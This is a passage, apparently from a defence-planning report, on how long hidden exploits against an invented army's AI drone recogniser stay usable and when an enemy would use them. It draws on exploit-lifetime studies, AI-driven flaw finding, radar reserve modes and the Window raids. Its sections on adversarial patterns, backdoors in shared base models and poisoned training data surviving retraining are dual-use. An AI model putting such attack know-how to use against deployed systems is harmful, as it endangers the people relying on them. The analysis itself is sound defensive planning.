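They then let the gain rise or fall at random by a fixed step each period and simulated 10,000 histories of ten periods. Launching in the last period usually did best when the steps were small, and launching early usually did best when they were ten times larger. In their version of Stuxnet, however, immediate launch was always best with small steps and best only about 35 percent of the time with larger ones. Uncertainty about future gains can apparently make the best date earlier or later. They also picked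 the best date for each history after seeing all of it, which no real holder can do. For the rare-earth cutoff, they assumed that the gain would rise in four periods out of five, and the last date was best about half the time. They agree with Axelrod and Iliev that China should have waited.

Both models have a single decision-maker facing a victim that makes no decisions, and both papers leave the two-sided version to future work. With two sides, persistence is partly the defender's choice. Axelrod and Iliev address some of this when they discuss the market in zero-days. As people put more effort into finding flaws, someone else becomes more likely to find a given one and sell it to the intended victim, so persistence falls and holders use their exploits sooner. A defender that pays people to attack its own recogniser should have a similar effect. If both sides hold exploits, each may also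 fear that the other will strike first, which adds pressure to act early.

A holder may even have a reason to reveal an exploit in peacetime. Axelrod credits William R. Harris with the point that, when a long peace seems likely, a holder can benefit from using a surprise to influence what the other side buys and how it arranges its forces. In the invented case, the neighbour could publicly defeat a few drones, hoping the defender would scrap the other 597 or so even though they still work for many uses.

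### What the holder cannot know about its own exploit

The formula treats P and S as known numbers. Axelrod and Iliev offer benchmarks from web browsers and computer worms, but measured lifetimes of software exploits may not apply to trained models. The holder may not know whether its exploit still works, because it usually can't test the exploit on the real target without revealing it. The neighbour can test its paint on the drone it recovered, but that drone runs the software it had on the day it crashed. The rest of the fleet is updated every two months, so after two years it is 12 versions ahead.

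Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the pattern will work whenever it is needed, in peace or war. Every gain in the formula then shrinks to 60 percent. With persistence at 0.9, the value of waiting falls from 14.2 to 8.5 and the value of immediate use from 8.6 to 5.2. Because both shrink in proportion, the break-even persistence is still 0.74, and a constant doubt doesn't lead the holder to use the exploit any sooner.

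The doubt does make it riskier to build a war plan on the exploit. Suppose the neighbour's generals think their invasion has an 80 percent chance of success if the drones miss and a 20 percent chance if they hit. If the exploit were sure to work, they would expect an 80 percent chance of success. If it had a 60 percent chance of working, they should expect 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 56 percent. The model ignores this kind of risk because it maximises the average gain, as Axelrod acknowledged of the 1979 version. A cautious government would probably add the exploit to an invasion that it thought could succeed anyway, and would be less likely to invade just because it had the exploit. The defender should plan for the exploit to be used in an attack that would be strong without it.

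Doubt about whether the pattern works can affect the timing if it changes over time. If the pattern becomes less likely to work with every update, the effect is the same as lower persistence, and the holder has more reason to act early. If the holder can easily find out whether the pattern works, a small trial may be worth the risk. Driving one painted lorry past the border during an exercise might not arouse suspicion, so the defender should investigate odd recognition errors in peacetime even when they do no harm.

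### The case that hidden operations disappoint

A more sceptical view is that covert digital attacks tend to fail or fall short even when the attacker has had years to prepare. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that such operations trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting work to producing an effect. Intensity covers how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's hold over the system it has entered and over what happens next. An attacker that hurries learns less about the target and makes mistakes, while one that enters more systems is more likely to be noticed. One that takes great care may need years, during which the victim may discover the intrusion.

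He tested this on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | About 3 months | Staff restored the system from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes; the planned physical damage failed |
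| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Measurable harm to Ukraine's economy, but the malware spread out of control |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected, most of them in Russia |

Several of these failures came from small gaps in the attackers' knowledge. In 2014 they overlooked the backups. In 2016, after 31 months of work, they did not notice that the target equipment reversed network addresses, so their commands had no effect. They were lucky in 2015, because the power companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it. Maschmeyer (2022) concluded that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, an exploit saved for the first day of a war would be used when it is least dependable.

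His evidence covers one campaign, which he chose because he expected the constraints to be weakest there. Healey (2022) disputed the conclusion that cyber operations are of limited use. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, draws on 20 years in American cyber operations to argue that the trade-off between speed, intensity and control reflects how US Cyber Command was built. He says that a few dozen operators who write their own tools can already deliver all three together, and that AI agents could spread their skills more widely. But he agrees that footholds in enemy networks are fragile and often unusable when a mission needs them.

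The trade-off applies unevenly to AI exploits. An enemy that plans to use an adversarial input doesn't need to maintain access to the drone. It can work slowly on its own copy of the model, and one pattern may fool every drone that shares the recogniser, so reaching 600 drones carries no more risk of discovery than reaching six. The enemy's weak point is control, because a pattern made for last year's version of the model could fail as completely as the reversed addresses did in Kyiv. A compromised update chain fits Maschmeyer's account much better, because the enemy has to stay hidden inside somebody else's network. A backdoor in a model lies between the two. The enemy needs no further contact with the backdoor once it is in place, but the defender has the model and can inspect it for as long as it likes.

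Urgency also depends on who starts the war. An aggressor that chooses the date can finish its preparations first, whereas a state drawn into an unexpected war has to use whatever it has. Even a brief disruption may be enough. Maschmeyer considers a six-hour power cut strategically negligible, which seems fair for a country of Ukraine's size, but six hours without drones could decide the brigade's battle.

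For the drone in the invented fleet, the pattern and a tailored jamming signal are the exploits an enemy is most likely to hold back. Using either one would reveal it, and each can stay effective as long as the recogniser or radio it targets stays much the same. A software flaw is harder to judge because its stealth depends on how the enemy uses it. It may work for years if the enemy only reads files quietly, which is a good reason to start now. It would probably work only once if the enemy used it to stop 600 drones from launching. If the staff find an intruder that has only been copying files, they should still ask what else it could have done with the same access.

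## Estimating how long a hidden exploit stays usable

In the worked example, the neighbour should wait for war if its exploit has a persistence above about 0.74. To use that figure, the staff need a rough estimate of how long real exploits last. Researchers have measured this for ordinary software, but exploits against trained models may last for more or less time.

### Two studies of software flaws from 2017

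In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 zero-day exploits that a private group had gathered over 14 years. They thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They counted an exploit as dead once its vulnerability became publicly known. Among the 127 exploits with a usable history, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter died within about 18 months, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average relies partly on a fitted curve.

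They also looked for traits that predict a long life and found none that was statistically significant. Exploits against open-source and closed-source software had almost identical survival curves. The data included so few deaths that real differences could have gone unnoticed, but they give the drone's manufacturer no evidence that keeping its code unpublished would make flaws stay hidden for a shorter or longer time. The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Seven of those died, after less than 18 months on average, perhaps because people other than the sellers also knew about them.

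Outsiders found about 5.8 percent of the stockpile in a typical year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two independent parties reported the same flaw to a software maker, and found a higher rate of 12.7 percent across 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. It was only 3.5 percent for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that figure is based on 57 flaws and patchy records. For example, OpenSSL's own list credits one discoverer for the Heartbleed flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other.

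These figures are from the corrected version of October 2017. Herr and Schneier (2017) had acknowledged two mistakes in the July version in *What You See Is What You Get*. The revision removed duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing software alone or from one person reporting twice, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they sampled different flaws. The RAND collection held exploits that specialists had built for actual use, often after manual analysis of the code. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of very popular products. Those makers pay for such reports, and many people search their products, so many of the flaws were probably easier to find. The studies also measured overlap differently. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that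 one secretive group already held, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties, including Google, found the same flaw.

Herr and colleagues could observe a second discovery only until the maker published a fix, so they probably missed some. They rejected RAND's estimate that outsiders find less than 1 percent of a stockpile within 90 days, because their own three-month figures were 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. They also pointed out that nobody outside RAND could check its small, private dataset. Even so, RAND's exploits are more like those an enemy would save for a war. The higher rates are a better guide to any popular component inside the drone, such as a video library that thousands of outsiders examine.

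### Turning a lifetime into persistence

A constant hazard means that an exploit is equally likely to die in any year, however old it is. Under that assumption, an exploit with an average life of L years has a persistence of

P = e^(−1/L)

For L = 6.9, the formula gives e^(−0.145), or about 0.87. The two ends of RAND's confidence interval give 0.83 and 0.89. All three are above 0.74, so with the invented stakes of the worked example, the owner of a typical software exploit in 2017 should have waited for war. A persistence of 0.74 corresponds to an average life of about 3.3 years, roughly half of what RAND found.

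Ablon and Bogart chose a constant hazard because it fitted their data reasonably well. Their quartiles suggest slightly faster losses at the start. If a quarter of exploits are lost in the first 1.51 years, about 83% survive each year in that period. Between then and 9.53 years, about 87% survive each year. An exploit that has stayed secret for two years may therefore be slightly more likely than a new one to survive the next year.

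The survival analysis is a better source for persistence than the 5.8 percent discovery rate, which would give 0.94 when subtracted from one. The discovery rate is the median of many yearly figures, and the stockpile behind it included exploits whose status was uncertain or whose vulnerability had already disappeared. The survival analysis left those exploits out.

Even a persistence of 0.87 accounts only for exploits lost to discovery. Programmers had removed the vulnerabilities behind another 21 of the 207 while rewriting code for other reasons, apparently without noticing them. The owner loses the exploit either way. The survival analysis excluded these cases, although exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that rewriting was the most common reason their exploits stopped working. Outsiders had exposed 75 exploits in the full collection, or 3.6 for each one lost to rewriting. If the same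 proportion held every year, including losses to rewriting would lower persistence from 0.87 to about 0.83.

Exploits can stay usable longer against old equipment. Thirteen exploits worked against products that their makers no longer maintained. Ablon and Bogart called these vulnerabilities immortal because no fix would ever come. They also found a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched in its own product but that remained in another company's product containing the same code. A drone's motor controller could easily have either problem if nobody has updated its software since the drone entered service.

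Axelrod and Iliev had assumed that exploits last longer than either 2017 study supports. They cited data in which other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws over three years, and concluded that an exploit using such a flaw would have a persistence close to 1.0. The later Chrome figure is at least twice as high, and Herr and colleagues reported it as a one-year rate.

### AI systems that find old flaws and build new exploits

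Both 2017 studies measured how fast people found flaws with the tools of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that could do much of this work without help. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asking the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and letting it read, run and test the code. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, then used another copy to check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

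The model found a 27-year-old flaw that can be used to crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a flaw that 16 years of human review and automatic testing had missed. The mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. So rewriting code, which had removed 21 vulnerabilities from the RAND collection, can also create them.

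Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check few of these claims at first, because fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had been fully patched by April and Anthropic kept the rest secret. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that others could later confirm it already had them. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

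This kind of search shortens the expected life of a software exploit held in reserve. If AI systems doubled the yearly rate at which outsiders expose such flaws, persistence would fall from RAND's average of 0.87 to about 0.75, almost exactly the break-even value. If the rate tripled, persistence would be about 0.65, and the owner in the worked example should stop waiting. Those multipliers are invented, and Carlini and colleagues could not know how many of the flaws they discovered were already in somebody's stockpile. An exploit also keeps working after its flaw is found, until a fix reaches the target. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of published vulnerabilities were still unpatched after a month, and a drone sitting in a depot may wait much longer for a fix.

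The same tools also help the owner replace the exploits it loses. In the RAND collection, the median time to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit was 22 days. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. In a test on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since patched, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this a step-change in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* and say that the model's ability to combine small exploits into complete attacks worried them most.

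The defender should therefore distinguish the chance that a particular exploit survives the year from the chance that the enemy has a working exploit on the first day of a war. The first is probably falling for software, but the second may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy holds five software exploits, any one of which would stop the drones from launching. If each has a 0.6 chance of surviving the year and they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. An enemy that can build a replacement overnight needs fewer in reserve.

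Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because they can fix flaws before releasing new code, but they expect the transition to be difficult. The benefit to defenders depends largely on who searches for the flaws. Volunteers and companies now have good reason to scan the open-source components that the drone shares with civilian products. The drone's own code benefits only if the manufacturer searches it, and an enemy who recovers a drone can search the same software. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also work on programs whose source code was not public.

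### Why retraining may leave a weakness in place

Neither 2017 study covered trained models. How long an adversarial input keeps working depends on transfer, the tendency of an input made for one model to fool another. Each new version of the drone's recogniser is in effect another model, so the neighbour's pattern must transfer to that version to keep working.

Transfer happens because models trained on similar pictures for the same task tend to learn similar rules. If a recogniser has learned to treat churned-up earth as part of a tank, a version retrained from scratch on similar pictures will probably learn to do the same, because the weakness comes from the pictures. The numbers inside the two versions may still look completely different.

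In RAND's classifier experiment, about 85 percent of the damage carried over when the attacker had only a copy of the model trained on different pictures. The experiment compared models that existed at the same time, so it didn't measure how much would carry over after a year of updates to one military recogniser, which is the figure the staff need. The 85 percent is also an average over many digitally altered pictures, not the probability that one particular painted pattern will still work.

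Retraining restored the radar detector in RAND's other experiment because the engineers knew about the reflectors. In peacetime, the drone's manufacturer has no pictures of the secret pattern to add to the training data. Its routine updates add more pictures of tanks, weather and farmland, which may give the drone no protection against the pattern.

A backdoor also survives retraining from scratch if the poisoned pictures stay in the training set, because the new model learns it again. If the backdoor came with the downloaded base model, every version built on that model may inherit it.

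### Updates that break an exploit by accident

The pattern may not work for long because the system it targets keeps changing. The manufacturer issues six versions a year, and any of them could defeat the pattern without either side knowing. Training on new winter pictures might make the model rely more on a turret's outline than on its surface. A change of base model could remove many weaknesses at once and introduce others. Replacing the daylight camera with a thermal one would probably make ordinary paint useless, but switching to a similar camera from another supplier might make little difference, judging by RAND's test with blurred pictures.

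Small differences in the pattern's chance of surviving each update compound over a year of six updates. At 95 percent per update, its persistence is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, right at the break-even value. At 98 percent it is 0.89, and at 90 percent it is 0.53.

This calculation assumes that every pattern is equally fragile, which is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all patterns exploit something deep in the training data and survive each update with a probability of 0.99, while the other half depend on a quirk of one version and survive with a probability of 0.8. About 60 percent of all patterns then last the first year, and about 79 percent of those last the second, because most of the fragile ones have already gone. A pattern that has survived several updates is therefore more dangerous than a new one, because it is more likely to survive the next update.

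The enemy can also improve its odds by obtaining newer versions of the drone. It doesn't have to paint its tanks until shortly before the invasion, so it can revise the pattern each time. Frequent updates help most if the enemy can't easily obtain them.

The manufacturer can partly measure how long exploits stay usable if it keeps every old version of its recogniser. A red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, could design patterns to fool last year's version without looking at anything newer, then test them on each later version. If 26 of 40 patterns still worked a year later, the estimated one-year survival rate would be 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.78. The true uncertainty would be greater, because one team's patterns probably resemble each other and an enemy may have better ones.

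### Assigning a range to each class of exploit

Nobody knows enough to give persistence a single value, so the staff can use five steps to assign a range to each of the four classes of exploit.

1. List everything that could stop the exploit from working within a year if the enemy leaves it unused: discovery followed by a fix, a routine update, a new sensor, a new supplier.
2. Take a starting value from the closest available measurement, and note how far that case is from the drone.
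3. Set the low end by assuming that most of these events happen, and the high end by assuming that almost none do. If updates matter, estimate survival per update and convert it to a year.
4. Replace guesses with the manufacturer's own test results where it has them, but keep the range at least as wide as the test's uncertainty.
5. Compare the range with the break-even value. If any part of the range lies above it, plan on the enemy holding such an exploit.

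For flaws in software that still receives updates, the high end can be 0.89, the top of RAND's confidence interval. For the low end, the staff might take the bottom of that interval, double the discovery rate to allow for AI, and add the losses from code rewriting, which gives about 0.66. Rounding outwards gives a range of 0.65 to 0.9. The other ranges in the table are judgements about the invented drone, based on much less measurement.

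| Class of exploit | Persistence over one year | What would move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs to the camera | 0.5 to 0.95 | Down with a new type of sensor or base model; up if updates mostly add similar pictures |
| Poisoned data or a planted backdoor | 0.2 to 0.95 | Near the bottom if the manufacturer will replace the base model and training data this year; near the top if it keeps both |
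| Flaws in software and the update chain | 0.65 to 0.9 | Down if the manufacturer searches its own code with AI; above 0.9 for parts that nobody maintains |
| Attacks on links, navigation and data | 0.6 to 0.98 | Near the top if the weakness is in an antenna or receiver; lower if new settings or a database check would remove it |

All four ranges include values above 0.74, so the staff can't rule out any class by arguing that the enemy would already have used it. They should also use both ends of each range in later calculations, because the gap widens with time. In the invented case, the neighbour recovered its drone two years before the invasion. The pattern would have a 25 percent chance of still working on the day of the invasion at a persistence of 0.5, and a 90 percent chance at 0.95.

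## How radar and jamming forces keep capabilities secret for war

Radar and jamming units have kept capabilities secret for wartime use since the Second World War. They usually do this by leaving some settings or procedures of a radar, jammer, radio or weapon unused in peacetime, so that an enemy cannot prepare for them. These are called wartime reserve modes. Decades of experience with them show what states gain and lose by holding a capability back.

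### What a force reserves and how it keeps the secret

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on military use of the radio spectrum, *JP 3-85* (2020), defines reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures that help if opposing commanders don't know or understand them beforehand. Commanders who did could exploit or neutralise them. The definition covers sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. A radar might reserve a band of frequencies or a waveform (the shape and timing of its pulses), a jammer might reserve a technique, and a missile crew might reserve a procedure, such as switching on its radar only after launch. The Joint Chiefs' *Electronic Warfare* (2012) adds that opponents seldom, if ever, intercept such modes before a war or emergency.

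Neither definition specifies who may release a reserve mode. American joint commanders normally delegate the planning and supervision of electronic warfare to their operations staff. But a mode used in one region becomes known to opponents everywhere, so there is a good case for having someone more senior decide when to release it.

Keeping a reserve mode secret mostly means never transmitting it where an opponent could record it. States routinely collect radar signals in peacetime, and some also probe, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as sending signals into an opponent's equipment to learn how it works. If a foreign aircraft flies along the border to see how the radars react, the radar crews have to respond in the ordinary mode even if the reserve mode would track it better. Emission control applies the same restraint across the whole force, using transmitters selectively to avoid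 giving information away. Engineers can still run the reserve mode in a shielded room, or feed the transmitter's power into a device that absorbs it.

### Why a warning receiver misses a new signal

Many aircraft carry a receiver that identifies radars by comparing their signals with a stored library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library has two entries for an enemy radar, both near 9.2 gigahertz. The radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds when it is searching and every 200 microseconds when it is guiding missiles. When a signal matches the missile-guidance entry, the receiver sounds a missile warning and starts the jamming that engineers chose for that radar.

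On the first day of a war, the radar guides its missiles at 8.6 gigahertz, with gaps between pulses that vary from 310 to 470 microseconds. The receiver picks up the pulses but finds no matching entry. Depending on its design, it may report an unknown signal, pick the nearest wrong entry or discard the signal as interference. In each case the pilot gets no missile warning and no suitable jamming. Broadly similar surprises hurt Israeli aircrews in 1973 and Syrian missile crews in 1982.

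Engineers could widen each library entry to cover similar signals, but then a ship's navigation radar might set off the missile warning. The usual remedy is to record the new signal, work out what it means and add it to the library. This requires someone to encounter the signal first, which in this example happens during a missile attack.

Software gives a radar many more possible modes. The circuits of older radars fixed most pulse settings, but a software-defined radar builds its pulses from instructions that engineers can rewrite. With 20 frequencies, 12 pulse gaps and 5 pulse lengths (also invented), it would have 1,200 combinations, and an opponent that had recorded 30 would have seen 2.5 percent of them. This exaggerates the problem, because many of the other combinations would be useless or very similar to recorded ones, and the antenna and transmitter still limit what the radar can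 do. But engineers could also write a new mode the week before a war, leaving opponents almost no time to steal or record it. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare* (2002) already listed programmable and adaptable modes among new enemy capabilities.

### Window and the Hamburg raid of July 1943

Window was the British code name for bundles of metallised paper strips that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects that radar's signal, so a cloud of strips can hide an aircraft among false echoes. Anyone who found a strip could measure it and make more.

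In April 1942, the Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's armed forces, agreed to use Window. Britain withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would also affect the radars inside night fighters, including British ones if Germany copied the idea. By then Window was common gossip in the Royal Air Force, and it soon inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that its trials had failed. In October, scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought this settled the case for using Window at once, but the head of Britain's fighter force still feared German retaliation, and a meeting in November postponed it again.

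Germany had developed its own strips, called Düppel, but held them back for fear that Britain would copy them. Each side left a working exploit unused because its own radars had the same weakness.

By March 1943, the Air Staff estimated that Window would save 35 percent of the bombers that Germany was shooting down, or 17 aircraft for every 1,000 sorties. This was optimistic because it assumed that the affected radars would become useless. Germany could send at most 150 to 200 long-range bombers against Britain in one night, and only 50 to 75 a night for several nights running. Britain still waited four more months to use Window. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* puts the whole delay at more than a year.

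Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943. It sent about 790 bombers and lost 12, according to The War Zone's *Horror Of ‘Firestorm’ Introduced By Europe’s Deadliest Bombing Raid 80 Years Ago*. The Air Staff's estimate implies that the enemy had been shooting down nearly 5 percent of sorties, which would be about 38 aircraft in a raid of that size. Bomber Command had suffered considerable losses in earlier raids on Hamburg and achieved little, according to the New Zealand official history on NZETC. Raids over the next ten days killed tens of thousands of people in the city.

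| Night (1943) | Target | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Hamburg | About 790 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 25–26 July | Essen | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| 27–28 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 23–24 August | Berlin | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |

Before Window, German controllers had used ground radar to guide individual fighters to individual bombers, each within its own zone. When the strips made this nearly impossible, the Germans expanded Wilde Sau (wild boar), a method they had first tried a few weeks earlier. Single-seat fighters gathered over the target and hunted by eye, using the light of searchlights and fires. Controllers also began to broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were heading, so that other fighters could join the stream and find their own targets.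 Over the following winter, night fighters received a new radar, the SN-2, which used a much longer wavelength, so the existing strips had little effect on it.

The greatest advantage therefore lasted only days, and the Germans recovered much of their strength within weeks. Loss rates can't date the recovery exactly, because they also depended on weather, distance, crews and aircraft. A violent storm disrupted the last Hamburg raid, and Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight. The Canadian official history attributes one bomber group's heavy losses earlier that year mainly to inexperience. Losses might also have been higher without Window, which the bombers kept using. The recovery is encouraging for defenders because the quickest remedy was a way of fighting that hardly needed the blinded radars and that the Germans had already tried.

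### What secrecy costs the force that keeps it

Under Air Force doctrine, American crews should train with electronic warfare if they expect to fight with it, but they can't train with a mode they aren't allowed to switch on. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a secret weapon will probably underperform if its users never practise under realistic conditions, and might not work at all. A shielded room has no rain, hills or competing radars, so a reserve mode may not be properly tested until it is used in battle.

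Planners may know as little as the crews. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe American special access programmes, which restrict each secret to a short list of people. Even in classified war games, some participants learn only that a capability exists and have to trust that it will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". A commander who knows so little can't judge how much of a plan should depend on the capability.

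Reserve modes can also confuse allies. If an allied ship's library lacks the reserve mode, its crew may mistake a friendly radar for a hostile one on the first day of the war. Telling allies in advance avoids the confusion but makes a leak more likely.

### The debate over concealing and revealing

A weapon also can't deter an opponent who doesn't know it exists. Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an opponent learns about them. In the 1960s, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. Simply announcing that such a capability exists may not deter an opponent, who has little reason to believe the claim.

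Green and Long advise governments deciding whether to reveal a capability to consider whether they have another way to get the same effect and how easily the opponent could respond. East German intelligence sources describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. Green and Long consider concealment the obvious choice in that case, because the programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, which showed that the Soviets were lying. The interception method was useful but not unique, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

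Green and Long (2020) similarly conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that, in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a capability if it can be duplicated and the opponent may be unable to counter it. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) respond by raising the risk of technological diffusion, in which a technology spreads to other states. A German copy of Window, for example, would have endangered British cities even if Germany had never found a way to counter the original.

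Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, argues for revealing more, because an opponent that discounts secret American weapons may overestimate its chances and start a war it could have avoided. He recommends choosing what to reveal and when, using the B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft and a series of missile-defence experiments as cases. Holmes agrees that a state can often show what a weapon does while hiding the technical details. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets know that the aircraft worked but reportedly fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, because stealth might have been just as hard to counter without it.

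In the invented case, Green and Long's criteria favour keeping the pattern secret. The defender could retrain its recogniser within days or weeks of seeing the neighbour's pattern, and the neighbour may have no other pattern to use. If it had ten, it would lose less by revealing one. The defender therefore learns very little from the absence of boasts about defeating its drones.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

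An exploit against a trained model resembles a reserve mode in that secrecy keeps it useful and the first use may give it away. But a reserve mode is part of its owner's equipment, so the owner can check every year that it still works, and the enemy cannot delete it by accident. The neighbour's pattern depends on a recogniser that belongs to the defender, and any of the recogniser's six updates a year might make the pattern useless without either side noticing.

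Window is the closer parallel, because it too exploited the victim's equipment. But German radars used known wavelengths and changing them took new hardware, so Britain could wait more than a year and still expect the strips to work. The neighbour, whose captured drone is 12 software versions out of date, has much less reason to expect its exploit to work. Retraining can also repair a recogniser far faster than the Germans could introduce the SN-2. The history of radar is good evidence that states will hold a capability back for a long time, even when waiting does them serious harm, but it is a poor guide to how long an AI exploit would last.

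Britain's reason for waiting could apply to AI as well. If both armies build their recognisers on the same downloadable base model, a pattern that fools one army's recogniser may help that army fool the other's. The neighbour might then want to protect its own drones before using the pattern. But the defender can't rely on the neighbour waiting, because a neighbour with few such drones has little to fear from a copy.

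### Keeping a version of the recogniser in reserve

The defender can also protect itself by keeping a capability secret until war. It could train a second version of the recogniser, keep it off any drone an enemy might recover, and switch to it when war begins. The neighbour could still guess at the reserve version's weaknesses, but it couldn't test its pattern on that version.

A reserve version helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the one in regular use. In RAND's experiment, spare models trained on separate parts of the same data did no better under attack than a single model. A reserve version with a different base model and different training pictures has a better chance, and one that also uses a second kind of sensor probably has the best chance.

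The defender loses field experience, because the reserve version misses the exercises that expose the ordinary one to fog, mud and unfamiliar allied vehicles. Operators also don't learn what mistakes the reserve version tends to make. Flights over a closed range can make up for some of this. Engineers also have to keep adding pictures of new vehicles, or the reserve version will slowly go out of date.

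Whether to start a war with the reserve version depends on how likely the enemy is to have a working exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary version recognises 94 percent of tanks and the less practised reserve 85 percent. A pattern that works cuts either one to 10 percent, and a pattern made for the ordinary version has a 30 percent chance of also working on the reserve. If p is the probability that the enemy has a pattern that works on the ordinary version, the expected recognition rates in percent are

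Ordinary version: 94 − 84p

Reserve version: 85 − 0.3 × 75p = 85 − 22.5p

The two are equal when p is about 0.15. Above that, the defender does better on average by starting with the reserve. The 85 percent figure is the least reliable in the comparison because it comes from the least-tested version. If the true figure were 75 percent, the break-even probability would rise to about 0.3.

The switch also has to be quick. Loading 600 drones by hand would take the 200 hours of labour estimated earlier. The manufacturer could instead store an encrypted copy of the reserve version on every drone and send out the key when war begins, but an enemy with access to the update chain could then tamper with both versions. Someone must have the authority to release the key and decide whether a border clash is serious enough to do so. Once the enemy recovers a drone with the reserve version unlocked, it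 can start looking for weaknesses in that version too.

By Mahnken's reasoning, the defender might announce that it has a reserve version and reveal nothing else about it. In the earlier example, the neighbour's generals gave their invasion a 56 percent chance of success when they thought the pattern had a 60 percent chance of working. If the announcement lowered their confidence in the pattern to 30 percent, their estimate for the invasion would fall to 38 percent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20). But they might dismiss the announcement as a bluff, and the defender could prove otherwise only by showing them some of what it wanted to hide.

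## What surprise did in the Arab–Israeli wars of 1973 and 1982

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel under cover of a Soviet missile that Israeli aircraft could not jam. In one afternoon in June 1982, Israel wrecked a Syrian force built mainly around the same missile. The wars are useful to compare because Israel prepared the second surprise after suffering the first. Tovy, in *The Struggle for Air Superiority*, treats the air wars of 1967 to 1982 as one case study of the struggle between aircraft and the weapons meant to stop them. The wars give the staff of the invented brigade some evidence of how much of a force a technical surprise can disable and how quickly the force recovers.

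### Why Israeli jammers did not work on the SA-6

On 6 October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian tanks attacked the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in 1967. It kept a small standing army and needed time to call up reservists, so it relied heavily on its air force, which received half of all defence spending according to *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF* (Doyle, 2019).

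Israeli aircrews were already familiar with two older Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, the SA-2 and SA-3. With both, a radar on the ground tracks the aircraft using short pulses, and a transmitter radios steering commands to the missile, which cannot detect the target itself. A jammer can therefore protect the aircraft by interfering with the ground radar.

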